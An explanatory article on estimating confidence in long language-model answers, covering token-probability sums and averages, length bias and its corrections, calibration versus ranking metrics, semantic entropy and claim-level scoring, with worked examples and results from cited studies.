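# Uncertainty in long language-model answers: the limits of token probabilities and the assessment of separate qualities

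## What is a confidence score for a long answer, and how is it judged?

A confidence score is a number attached to a language model's output that should be higher when the output is more likely to be good. Uncertainty quantification, the field that studies such scores, predates today's language models and developed around tasks with one right answer, such as naming the object in a photograph. Language models also write long-form answers, such as summaries, biographies, stories and plans, which have several sentences or steps and can be partly right. It is much less clear what a confidence score refers to for these answers.

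Suppose a model writes a six-sentence summary of a report on a drug trial. The summary makes twelve checkable statements. Eleven are right, and one gives the start of the trial as 2019 instead of 2018. The summary includes four of the report's five main findings, omitting that side effects were more common in patients over seventy. A label beside the text reads "80% confident", which could mean several things. It could be the chance that the summary contains no errors, though the wrong date means that it does contain one. It could be an estimate of the share of statements that are right (here 92%) or of the share of main findings included (here 80%). It could also be the chance that a doctor would accept the summary as it stands.

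### The probability of a text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses the prompt and the text written so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models*, 2025). A selection rule then either picks the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities. The chosen token is added to the text, and the process repeats. *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation with Large Language Models* (Herbold and Lemmerich, 2026) represents this process as a tree in which every branch carries the probability of one next token and every path from the root is a possible text.

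To get the probability of a whole text, multiply along its path. For a prompt x and an answer y made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, this is the chain rule:

p(y | x) = ∏ₜ p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 make a text with probability 0.36. Long products soon become too small to handle comfortably, so researchers take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

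log p(y | x) = Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

In the example, the sequence log-probability is the sum −0.11 − 0.69 − 0.22 = −1.02, which is the natural logarithm of 0.36. Adding a token can never raise this sum, which makes it hard to compare short and long answers fairly.

The formula is exact, but it measures only how likely the model was to write precisely this text. The total probability is divided among a great many possible texts. Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, studied translation models with a vocabulary of 40,000 tokens, which allows about 10⁴⁶ different outputs of only ten tokens.

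Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, describe the chain-rule product as the text counterpart of a classifier's confidence. The parallel is limited because text can express the same answer in many ways, whereas a classifier that labels photographs has only one label for "cat". In an example from Herbold and Lemmerich, a model asked for the capital of Scotland may write "The capital of Scotland is Edinburgh." or "It is Edinburgh." If it writes the first 55% of the time and the second 40%, neither text has a probability above 0.55, although the model answers correctly at least 95% of the time.

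Shorinwa and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which an early token is wrong and all the later ones are highly probable given the mistake. For example, if the trial summary wrongly gives 2019 as the year the study started, a sentence about "its second year, 2020" is a likely continuation.

In *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose that a confidence score s(x, a) should approximate the probability that C(x, a) = 1, where C(x, a) is 1 if answer a to prompt x is correct and 0 if it is not. The probability of the text is not part of this definition, though it may be one input to the score. Hu and colleagues use "uncertainty" only for the spread of a model's possible answers to a prompt, regardless of which answer it gives. Shorinwa and colleagues, like much of the literature, treat uncertainty and lack of confidence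 as mostly interchangeable.

Confidence scores can also be based on information other than token probabilities. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, compared 19 methods, some of which average or weight the token probabilities. Consistency-based scores come from sampling several answers to the same prompt and measuring how far they agree. A verbalised confidence is the figure or phrase that the model gives when asked how sure it is; according to Shorinwa and colleagues, the figures bunch between 80% and 100%, often in multiples of five. Other methods use the internal activations, the numbers that the model's layers compute while producing each token. Many commercial models don't give full access to their internals, so sampling and asking may be the only options.

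### Calibration and ranking

A score is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 80% of answers scored 0.8 should be right. In the notation of Hu and colleagues, a perfectly calibrated score S satisfies Pr(C = 1 | S = t) = t for every t between 0 and 1. Ranking is how well a score places good outputs above bad ones, whatever its numerical values. A score can have either property without the other.

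The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The analyst sorts the scored answers into bins (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on) and compares, within each bin, the average score with the share of answers that are right. ECE is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its size:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · |aₖ − cₖ|

Here nₖ of the n answers fall into bin k, aₖ is the share of them that are right, and cₖ is their average confidence score. The ideal value of the formula is zero.

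The most common measure for ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct item has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with a tie counting as half. AUROC is 0.5 on average for random scores and 1 for perfect separation.

The prediction-rejection ratio, PRR, measures ranking by simulating a use of the score. Remove the answers one after another, least confident first, and plot the average quality of those that remain. Then draw the same curve for removal at random, and for an oracle that always removes the worst answer left. In the compact form found in *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), the ratio is

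PRR = (area for the score − area for random) / (area for the oracle − area for random)

A PRR of 1 matches the oracle, and a PRR of 0 is no better than chance. A negative value means the confidence score tends to be higher for worse outputs. Malinin and Gales replace each rejected output with a correct one from a human instead of discarding it, but the logic is the same. PRR has an advantage over AUROC for longer texts because it can use graded quality, whereas AUROC needs every output to be marked right or wrong.

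Four invented answers show how far calibration and ranking can drift apart.

| Answer | Score | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | yes |
| B | 0.96 | yes |
| C | 0.94 | no |
| D | 0.92 | no |

Both correct answers score higher than both incorrect ones, so AUROC is 1. Removing the lowest-scoring answers first takes out D and then C, as the oracle would, so PRR is also 1. But all four scores fall in the bin from 0.9 to 1, where the average score is 0.95 and only half of the answers are correct, so ECE is 0.45, which is very poor.

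If B is instead wrong and C right, ECE stays at 0.45 because the averages in the bin have not changed, but AUROC drops to 0.75 and PRR to about 0.57 (averaging over the four points of each curve). A score of 0.5 for every answer would have an ECE of 0 but an AUROC of 0.5, so it would not help in deciding which answer to check.

Among real scores, too, the one that ranks statements best can be poorly calibrated. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, scored individual statements from the long answers of five language models. On science and geography questions to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best ranker was, narrowly, a score built on PageRank, the method that Google first used to order web pages. Its AUROC was 0.67, but its ECE was consistently above 0.6. This is probably because PageRank values are shares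 of a total of 1, spread over all the statements and answers in a graph. With dozens of statements, each share is tiny, whereas about 69% of the statements were right.

Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor ranking. With labelled examples, an analyst can fit a strictly increasing function that maps raw scores to observed frequencies. Such a function keeps the scores in the same order, so it cannot repair a bad ranking.

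### Claims and aspects

All of these measures require a definition of a good answer. Defining one is easy for a short factual question such as "Who is the author of the novel 1984?", an example from Bakman and colleagues, because a grader can mark the answer right or wrong. Their other example, "Who is George Orwell?", calls for several sentences, which may mix true statements with invented ones. Bakman and colleagues consider a single score for such a response impractical and undesirable because it can't show which parts are wrong.

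The common remedy is to break the answer into claims, usually with the help of another language model. A claim is a single statement taken from a long answer that a reader can check separately, such as "the trial began in 2019". The choice of unit matters a good deal. Bouchard and colleagues had a language model grade biographies by Gemini 2.5 Flash against Wikipedia. Of the claims, 72% were right; of the sentences, only 46%. A sentence typically holds several claims, and one bad claim can spoil it. (They also left subjective claims out of the first count but kept all sentences in the second, so part of the gap may come from that.)

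Checking the trial summary claim by claim catches the wrong date but not the missing finding, because the summary makes no claim about older patients. To catch the omission, a reader has to judge the answer on a different aspect. An aspect is a single quality on which an answer is judged, such as correctness, completeness or creativity. The summary scores eleven out of twelve for correctness and four out of five for completeness, and correcting the date would not change the completeness score.

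Herbold and Lemmerich similarly demand that anyone who measures uncertainty first specify the property being measured, which could be exact wording, meaning, tone, the logical steps or correctness. For example, a model that gives the same facts in new words every time is certain in meaning but uncertain in wording.

In principle, calibration extends easily to aspects other than correctness. Liu and colleagues note that some tasks, such as summarisation, have no notion of a "correct" answer, so they instead use a function that grades any output. Calibration then means that outputs with a confidence score of c have an average grade of c. This works for any grade between 0 and 1, including one for creativity, but it is hard to find a grade that can be trusted.

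Malinin and Gales ran into this problem with a score based on the average log-probability per token. Its PRR was between 66% and 72% on speech recognition, where counting wrong words is an objective test. On translation it was 46% for English to German and 39% for English to French. They attributed much of the difference to how translations were graded. The grade depends on how closely the wording matches a reference translation, so a good translation that uses different words gets a lower grade. Most studies of long answers have assessed only factual correctness, and there is little evidence about scores for other aspects.

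### Acting on a score

A system can use a confidence score to abstain (decline to answer) when the score is too low, flag doubtful passages for the reader, drop those passages, or pass the case on to a person or a stronger model. When Bouchard and colleagues dropped the lower-scoring half of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, the share of correct claims rose from 72% to about 90%, though the biographies also became less complete.

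Some of these uses need only a good ranking. A hospital with enough staff to check half of its summaries can check the half with the lowest scores, which would catch both errors among the four answers in the table. Other uses need calibration. If missing an error is ten times as bad as having to do a check, an answer is worth checking whenever its chance of error exceeds 10%. All four scores in the table are above 0.9, which implies a chance of error below 10%, so a hospital following this rule would check none of the answers and miss both errors.

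A threshold tuned on labelled examples can make up for poor calibration if the new cases resemble those examples. Bakman and colleagues set thresholds to catch a target share of wrong answers, then measured how far the actual share was from the target. One of their scores comes from asking the model whether its own answer is true. For that score, with Meta's Llama 3 8B answering trivia questions, the average gap was 3.5 percentage points when the threshold came from other trivia questions and 25.5 points when it came from school mathematics problems.

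Hu and colleagues reviewed developers' technical reports for major models released after GPT-4, up to GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, and found no calibration metrics in any of them. Anyone who wants to know how often one of these models is correct when its stated confidence is 80% has to collect labelled answers and measure it.

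## Why does adding up token log-probabilities mislead when answers differ in length?

No token can raise the sequence log-probability, so a long answer tends to get a lower total than a short one, regardless of content. Suppose a model answers one question in 20 tokens, each with probability 0.9, and another in 200 tokens, each with probability 0.98. The log-probabilities sum to 20 × ln 0.9 = −2.11 for the first answer and 200 × ln 0.98 = −4.04 for the second. Every token in the second answer is more probable than any token in the first, but the first answer as a whole is about seven times as probable (0.12 against 0.018).

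The usual remedy is length normalisation, which means dividing the sum by the number of tokens T:

average log-probability = (1/T) · Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

This gives −0.105 for the short answer and −0.020 for the long one, so the order reverses. Exponentiating these averages gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.9 for the short answer and 0.98 for the long one. Many papers call the same average "perplexity", although perplexity is strictly the exponential of the negated average.

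Whether a longer answer should score lower depends on the purpose of the score. A long answer has more chances to contain a mistake. If each claim has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, a one-claim answer is free of errors 95% of the time and a ten-claim answer only about 60% of the time. Some penalty for length therefore makes sense for someone who needs answers without a single error, but not for someone who cares about the share of correct claims, because the expected share is 95% in both cases. Adding up log-probabilities penalizes length for either purpose, and the penalty grows with the number of tokens rather than claims, so making the same ten claims in twice as many words will normally lower the score.

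Averaging has a different weakness. Answers A and B in the table are the two described above. Answers C and D both have 200 tokens, and the improbable token in C is the year in which a drug trial began.

| Answer | Token probabilities | Sum | Average | Lowest token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 at 0.9 | −2.11 | −0.1054 | 0.9 |
| B | 200 at 0.98 | −4.04 | −0.0202 | 0.98 |
| C | 199 at 0.99, one at 0.05 | −5.00 | −0.0250 | 0.05 |
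| D | 200 at 0.975 | −5.06 | −0.0253 | 0.975 |

The average log-probability is slightly higher for C than for D, although the key fact in C is a guess. The sum is also higher for C, since the two answers are equally long. An unlikely token lowers the average less in a longer answer. One token with probability 0.05 lowers it by about 0.15 in a 20-token answer, by 0.015 in a 200-token answer and by 0.0015 in a 2,000-token answer.

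Scoring each answer by its least probable token would flag C. But this minimum is also biased by length, because a longer text has more chances to include an improbable token. That token may also be an unusual adjective rather than a wrong date.

### The early record of length normalisation

In their 2020 study of translation and speech recognition, Malinin and Gales normalised all the main uncertainty measures by length because a model's distribution over long outputs can have higher entropy than its distribution over short ones. Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability. Dividing it by length gives a rate per token, so short and long outputs can be compared.

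They also measured how much dividing by length helped, using ensembles, which are groups of models that differ only in their random starting weights and pool their predictions. For transcripts of audiobooks, the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) of the log-probability score rose from 56% to 69% on clear recordings and from 54% to 76% on harder ones. It rose even more, from 27% to 67%, on recorded meetings, which were unlike the audiobooks in the training data. For news translations from English to German, it rose from 31% to 47%.

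The exception came from another task, in which the score had to separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. Malinin and Gales gave French sentences to the English-to-German system. Normalisation lowered the AUROC of the best ensemble-disagreement measure on this task from 88% to 80%, and that of the plain log-probability score from 51% to 22%. An AUROC of 22% means that the system usually assigned higher confidence to the French sentences, which it could not translate, than to the English ones.

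This happened because the system often copied the French words into its output, giving each a high probability. Malinin and Gales suggest that in a long sentence the copying is likely to fail somewhere, and that the models then disagree sharply about one token. The sum keeps that signal, whereas the average dilutes it, as it does the wrong year in answer C. German input also triggered copying, but there normalisation improved the measures of disagreement. Malinin and Gales suspect that the copying was less pronounced with German.

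In *Language Model Cascades*, Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024) compared the sum and the average of token log-probabilities as confidence scores for a cascade. A cascade saves money by giving every prompt to a small model first and passing only the hard ones to a larger model. A natural rule is to pass on a prompt when the small model's answer has a low confidence score. The study used FLAN-T5, a family of Google models with between 80 million and 11 billion parameters.

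On French-to-English translation, the sum passed on mostly long outputs to the larger model, and the average passed on too many short ones. An ideal rule based on the actual difference in quality between the two models' translations also favoured passing on long outputs, but only moderately. The small model's longest outputs often repeated the same phrase, so they were good candidates for a second attempt. Some preference for passing on long outputs was therefore justified, but the sum's preference was too strong and the average overcorrected.

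A plot of token probability against position helps explain the overcorrection. On average, later tokens in a translation were more probable, presumably because they had more context to narrow them down. A short output consists mostly of early tokens, so its average token probability is low even when the translation is good.

Gupta and colleagues then tried quantiles of an answer's token probabilities. Quantile 0 is the lowest probability, and quantile 0.8 is higher than about 80% of them. They also trained a small neural network to combine the quantiles, the sum and the average, using examples that recorded when the larger model did better. The table gives some of their results as the percentage improvement over passing prompts to the larger model at random.

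| Task | Sum | Average | Lowest token | 0.8 quantile | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | −13.1 | +3.6 | −13.1 | +2.4 | +15.5 |
| Swahili questions (TyDiQA) | +9.7 | −5.2 | +7.1 | −9.7 | +5.2 |
| Logical relation of two sentences (MNLI) | −2.6 | −0.3 | −2.0 | +7.3 | +10.4 |
| French-to-English translation | +2.8 | −1.0 | +2.8 | +2.2 | +3.0 |

No fixed quantile works for every task. The lowest token probability is a good guide for Swahili questions but worse than chance for trivia, and the reverse is true of the 0.8 quantile. The average doesn't reliably beat the sum either. Across all 17 datasets, the sum did better on nine, the average did better on four, and they tied on four. However, many of these tasks have answers of only a few words, so length bias can have little effect on them. The learned rule was the most consistent, but it needs labelled examples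 from the task.

The models in both studies are now of mostly historical interest. The opposite biases of the sum and the average have outlasted them.

### Subtracting the effect of length

Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, found the same biases in Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and EuroLLM, three newer models with eight or nine billion parameters. They used 2,000 examples from each of ten datasets. Eight contain translations into English, one contains single-sentence summaries of BBC articles (XSum) and one contains multi-step grade-school maths problems (GSM8K). They tested EuroLLM only on the translations.

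Their scores measure uncertainty, so a high value means low confidence. Sequence uncertainty, the summed log-probability with its sign reversed, rose with length for every model and dataset. Perplexity (here, the average log-probability with its sign reversed) and mean token entropy were designed to remove the effect of length, but both fell as answers got longer. In a few cases, the slope for perplexity was close to zero. Mean token entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability at each step, whichever token it then picks, and averages the result over the answer.

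UNCERTAINTY-LINE corrects a score after the fact. First, fit a straight line that predicts the uncertainty score u from the number of tokens |y|, using outputs from the same task:

û(y) = α|y| + β

Then subtract the prediction from the score:

corrected u(y) = u(y) − û(y)

Subtracting the fitted line leaves the residual, the part of the score that length does not predict. Suppose the fitted line for sequence uncertainty is û(y) = 1 + 0.02|y|. A typical 20-token answer then has an uncertainty of 1.4, and a typical 200-token answer 5.0. Answers A and B from the first table have uncertainties of 2.11 and 4.04, so their residuals are +0.71 and −0.96. A is more uncertain than usual for its length, and B is less so. This step needs no labels, because the line relates the score only to length.

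The drawback is that subtraction removes the whole linear trend, including any part that reflects quality. On the maths problems, longer solutions were more often wrong, and a good uncertainty score should rise with length there. On XSum, longer summaries did slightly better on a measure of agreement with the source article. For such tasks, Vashurin and colleagues fit a second line that predicts quality from length, this time using graded outputs:

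q̂(y) = δ|y| + γ

The corrected score then becomes

corrected u(y) = u(y) − û(y) − q̂(y)

If quality falls with length, q̂ is smaller for long answers, so subtracting it lowers their uncertainty less. The two lines must be on comparable scales, or one will outweigh the other.

For translation they use the first version because, they say, quality barely depends on length. Most of the slopes in their appendix are indeed small, but 45 of the 72 (one for each combination of three models, eight datasets and three automatic graders) are statistically significant at the 5% level.

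The average gains in PRR differed a good deal between tasks:

| Score | Translation | Summaries | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence uncertainty | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Perplexity | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

The translation figures use Comet, one of the three graders. The directions of the length trends explain much of the pattern. On the maths problems, sequence uncertainty rises with length and accuracy falls, so the length bias happens to match the real risk and correcting it doesn't help. Perplexity falls with length on the same problems, which makes long solutions look safer when they are riskier, so correction can improve it more. In translation, neither trend has much to do with quality, and removing the trend improves all three scores.

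The correction had some large effects that don't show in the averages. For Finnish-to-English translations by Llama, it raised the PRR of sequence uncertainty from 0.19 to 0.47, still below the 0.52 of plain perplexity. For Gemma's maths solutions, it raised the PRR of mean token entropy from 0.29 to 0.40. It barely improved a score based on how similar the wording of several sampled answers is, adding at most 0.03 on average for any task.

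The method's straight-line fit may not hold for reports of several pages. The study's translations are of news text and its summaries are one sentence long, so worked maths solutions are its closest examples of long answers. The slopes also vary between tasks, so each task probably needs its own fit. Where the second line is necessary, somebody has to grade examples. With those grades, an analyst could instead predict quality directly from the score and length together, much as Gupta and colleagues did with their learned rule.

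### When length itself is informative

Models tend to write longer reasoning for harder problems. A model that can solve a problem in three steps writes three steps, while one that runs into a contradiction may start again, try another method and still get the answer wrong. On such tasks, a score that ignores length loses evidence about whether the answer is correct.

*TokUR* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) makes small random changes to some of a model's weights and uses the resulting variants to compute an uncertainty value for each token of an answer. It then adds up these values without dividing by length. An ablation, which removes or changes one part of a method to see what it contributes, compared several scores with and without length normalisation. The figures below are AUROC percentages for separating right from wrong answers that Llama 3.2 1B, a small model, gave to competition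 maths (MATH500) and grade-school maths problems.

| Score | MATH500, normalised | MATH500, summed | GSM8K, normalised | GSM8K, summed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 55.4 | 79.4 | 69.0 | 73.7 |
| TokUR (total uncertainty) | 57.1 | 80.6 | 70.9 | 75.1 |
| Self-Certainty | 71.2 | 23.8 | 73.4 | 34.4 |

Normalising the log-probability score for length lowered its AUROC by 24 points on MATH500, to little better than chance. Preferring the shorter answer, without using any probabilities, had an AUROC of 76.3% on MATH500 and 65.7% on GSM8K. On DeepScaleR, a third set with harder problems, length alone had an AUROC of 78.7% and the summed log-probability had 82.6%.

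In TokUR's main comparison on MATH500, TokUR scores 80.6% and log-probability scores 55.4%, but TokUR is summed over tokens while log-probability is averaged. When both are summed, the gap shrinks from 25 points to about one, so most of TokUR's apparent advantage on this test comes from answer length, not from perturbing the weights.

Summing Self-Certainty has the opposite effect and makes long answers look more confident. Self-Certainty measures how far the model's distribution at each step is from treating all tokens as equally likely. This value is positive, so each additional token raises the total. The summed score's AUROC is 23.8%, almost exactly 100% minus the 76.3% for preferring short answers, so in effect it ranks answers by length, with longer ones first. Summing also lowered the AUROC of DeepConf, another score built from confidence at each token, from 71.8% to 25.8%.

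Zhang and colleagues also tested factual text, which is closer to the long answers people want to check. They had another language model judge each claim in responses by Qwen 2.5 3B, and 52% of the claims were right. In the half of the responses that the log-probability baseline rated most reliable, only 45% were right, compared with 60% in the half that TokUR's total uncertainty rated most reliable. If the baseline was again an average, as in the maths comparison, part of this difference may come from TokUR favouring shorter responses, which may avoid obscure details. There is no length-only baseline for these figures, so the size of that part is unknown.

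Length remains a strong signal of uncertainty in recent reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and Magistral 1.1 on four benchmarks covering specialist knowledge, olympiad maths and trivia. Using the number of generated tokens as the uncertainty score gave an average AUROC of 68.6%, compared with 66.9% for the average log-probability, 67.8% for semantic entropy (which compares the meanings of ten sampled answers) and 69.6% for TokUR. Counting tokens requires almost no extra computation, but it performed about as well as methods that need several extra runs of the model.

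Braun and colleagues then controlled for length. They sorted each model's answers to each benchmark into ten equally large groups by token count, calculated AUROC within each group and averaged the results. Under this test, a score can do well only by separating right from wrong answers of similar length. The AUROC of length alone fell to 52.4%, slightly above chance because answers within a group still differ a little in length. TokUR lost 9.4 points, while the average log-probability lost only 1.6. The average had done badly in the TokUR ablation, but with length controlled it scored about five points higher than TokUR.

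Braun and colleagues' own score, U-Lens, multiplies two quantities. The first is the entropy of the model's predictions, averaged over the reasoning. The second is based on the model's internal activations at the end of the reasoning, measured along four directions that represent ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. To find each direction, they work out which directions in the activations correspond to words that express that kind of doubt and to words that express certainty, then take the difference between the two.

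U-Lens had an AUROC of 71.1% before controlling for length and about 69% after. Average entropy alone had about 66% after the same control, so the activations added a modest amount of information that neither length nor entropy supplied. All four benchmarks grade only whether the final answer is right, not how well the reasoning is written.

Whether an evaluation should control for length depends on its purpose. A company that wants a person to check the tenth of a model's maths answers most likely to be wrong can reasonably use length to choose them, since long answers are wrong more often. A researcher who claims to have found a new signal of uncertainty needs a result that controls for length, because otherwise the signal may mostly reflect the number of tokens in each answer.

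Length is also an unreliable signal. If every user asks for a 500-word report, the number of tokens depends on the request and hardly at all on difficulty. Even for maths, a prompt change that leads a model to write longer answers would raise every sum without making any answer worse, so a threshold set before the change would flag too many answers.

### The case for the plain sum

*Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter, 2024) disputes that the sum needs repair, arguing that it has a better theoretical basis than the average, provided it is calculated from the right text.

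The argument starts from proper scoring rules, which grade a forecast by comparing its probabilities with what happened. A rule is proper if forecasters get the best expected grade by stating their true probabilities. Each such rule leads to its own measure of uncertainty. The common choice is the logarithmic score, −log p, where p is the probability the forecast gave to the outcome that occurred. Its expected value is the entropy over all possible texts. There are too many possible texts to list, so these methods must sample many answers and estimate the entropy from them.

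Aichberger and colleagues use the zero-one score instead, which depends only on the most probable text, y*. The resulting measure of uncertainty is

1 − p(y* | x)

For ranking, −log p(y* | x), the summed log-probability of y* with its sign reversed, works just as well because it always puts answers in the same order. Finding y*, the most probable answer, exactly would take an impossibly large search. Greedy decoding approximates it by picking the most probable token at every step. The negative log-likelihood of this greedy answer is called G-NLL, and computing it takes only one answer, with no sampling or second model.

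Greedy decoding can miss the most probable text because it picks the most probable token at each step. Suppose the most probable first token has probability 0.6 and its most probable continuation has probability 0.5, which gives a product of 0.30. A first token with probability 0.4 followed by one with probability 0.9 gives 0.36, but greedy decoding has already ruled out that sequence by picking the other first token. Even so, the greedy answer is usually a better approximation of y* than a random sample, which may include an unlikely token at any step.

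On this view, length normalisation damages the measure because it replaces the text's probability, which is the product of its token probabilities, with their geometric mean. The geometric mean is not a probability, since its values over all possible texts generally add up to more than 1. Aichberger and colleagues report that G-NLL matched or beat established methods, including sampling-based methods that require more computation, across a range of models, tasks and datasets.

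The derivation is sound, but it concerns the exact wording. If answers A and B are greedy answers, the zero-one measure gives them uncertainties of 0.88 and 0.98. For a 2,000-token report with a probability of 0.98 per token, the uncertainty is only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ below 1. This correctly reflects how rarely the model would write the same 2,000 tokens again, but it is very little help in judging whether the report is accurate. Aichberger and colleagues also separate the randomness of one model's outputs from doubt about whether the model's weights are right, and G-NLL covers only the first. A model that has learned a falsehood thoroughly can repeat it with high probability.

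The argument is most convincing for short factual answers with few alternative wordings, where the probability of the text is close to the probability of the answer. Vashurin and colleagues tested essentially the same quantity, the sum without length correction, on somewhat longer outputs. On grade-school maths solutions, the sum had a PRR of 0.32 for Llama and 0.30 for Gemma, while the average had 0.30 and 0.25. On single-sentence summaries, the sum had 0.33 and 0.35, and the average had 0.37 and 0.35.

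The translation results depend on which automatic grader is used. When Comet graded Llama's translations, the sum did better than the average on four of the eight datasets, worse on three and the same on one. When MetricX graded the same translations, the sum did worse on all eight.

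## What besides reliability changes a token's probability?

Even among answers of exactly 100 tokens each, a low-probability answer may be reliable and a high-probability one may be wrong, because at least four influences other than length also affect the probability.

### One meaning, several wordings

Suppose a model may answer a question in four ways. Three are phrasings of the right answer, each with probability 0.3, and the fourth is wrong and has probability 0.1. The entropy over the four texts, in nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms), is

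−3 × 0.3 ln 0.3 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 1.31

The maximum for four texts is ln 4 = 1.39, so the model seems to be close to guessing. But the three phrasings together give the right answer a probability of 0.9, and the entropy over meanings is only

−0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.33

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced semantic entropy to estimate this second quantity. It takes three steps.

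1. Sample several answers to the same prompt.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. The check includes the question, because "Paris" on its own isn't a statement, but as an answer to "What is the capital of France?" it entails "The capital of France is Paris".
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group c to get p(c | x), rescale these so that they sum to 1, and compute the entropy over groups:

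SE(x) = −Σ p(c | x) log p(c | x), summed over all groups c

A simpler variant uses each group's share of the samples instead of the token probabilities. If eight of ten sampled answers give Edinburgh and two give Glasgow, the semantic entropy is 0.50 nats, however the answers are worded.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets, sampling ten answers per question. It separated right from wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning. Both measures used length-normalised probabilities, so the gap comes from the grouping. A simpler variant that only counts the answers in each group did about as well, so the exact probabilities added little once the answers were grouped.

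The method's result depends on which answers it treats as having the same meaning. When Llama 2 was asked for the date the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, it sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year, but not vice versa, so the method put the answers in different groups and flagged a correct answer as probably invented.

The answers in these tests averaged about 100 characters. In longer answers, small differences like the one between a year and a full date are almost unavoidable. If a biography has ten optional details, such as a birthplace or a prize, and the model includes each one half the time, only one pair of biographies in 1,024 will contain exactly the same details. Ten samples will therefore almost always form ten groups and have the maximum entropy, ln 10 = 2.30, whether every statement in them is true or the model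 invented everything.

Farquhar and colleagues note that long passages may agree with each other only partially. Resampling one sentence at a time doesn't solve this, because a sentence about someone's family may be replaced by one about their profession. They therefore split biographies into claims and measure the semantic entropy of answers to questions about each claim.

The entailment check also gets worse as answers get longer. Kuhn and colleagues compared their classifier's judgements with hand labels for 300 answers, and it was right 92.7% of the time on trivia questions and 95.5% on questions about a given passage. In *Shifting Attention to Relevance*, Duan, Cheng and colleagues (2023) inspected results for 120 questions whose answers averaged more than 20 tokens and judged about 36.7% of the entailment decisions undesirable. Standard entailment models also did poorly in *SeSE* (2025)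 at judging whether a long response supports a short claim.

Newer variants mostly keep to short answers. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) replaces the entailment check with embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together, but it also targets short question answering. In *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) extract a terse answer from each sample and group those answers. That works for a maths problem, where only the final number matters, but a report has no equivalent answer to extract.

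### Several acceptable answers

Grouping by meaning doesn't help when the good answers differ in meaning. A model asked to name a river in France might choose the Loire, the Seine, the Rhône or the Garonne with equal probability. Each answer then has a probability of only 0.25, and the semantic entropy is 1.39 nats, even though all four are correct. Summaries, plans and stories also have many acceptable versions, and an improbable word may even be the better choice in a story.

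Flores, Ernst and Cheung (2025), in *Improving the Calibration of Confidence Scores in Text Generation*, propose two scores that look beyond the top answer. Both use beam search, a procedure that keeps many promising partial texts at each step, to find 100 highly probable outputs. The first score divides the probability of the best output by that of the k-th best:

ratio = p₁ / pₖ

A high ratio means that the model clearly prefers some outputs to others. The value of k is tuned on separate examples, and it tends to be larger for translation and summarisation than for questions with short answers. The second score, tail thinness, rescales the 100 probabilities to sum to 1 and adds up their squares:

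tail thinness = Σᵢ pᵢ²

It is 1 if one output has all the probability, 0.25 if four outputs share it equally and 0.01 if all 100 do.

The tests used two small models, BART Base and Flan-T5 Base, fine-tuned for each task. The table shows how well two of the scores ranked outputs by quality, measured as the Spearman correlation (1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones). "Average" is the average token probability of the top output.

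| Task | BART, average | BART, tail thinness | Flan-T5, average | Flan-T5, tail thinness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filipino–English translation | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| German–English translation | 0.03 | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| Russian–English translation | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.51 |
| Questions (HotpotQA) | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Questions (SQuAD) | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Summaries of debates | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
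| Summaries of Reddit posts | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| News summaries (XSum) | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.21 |

Flores and colleagues report absolute values, so their results don't show whether any score ranked outputs backwards. The better of their two scores beat all seven earlier methods on six of the nine datasets with BART and on four with Flan-T5.

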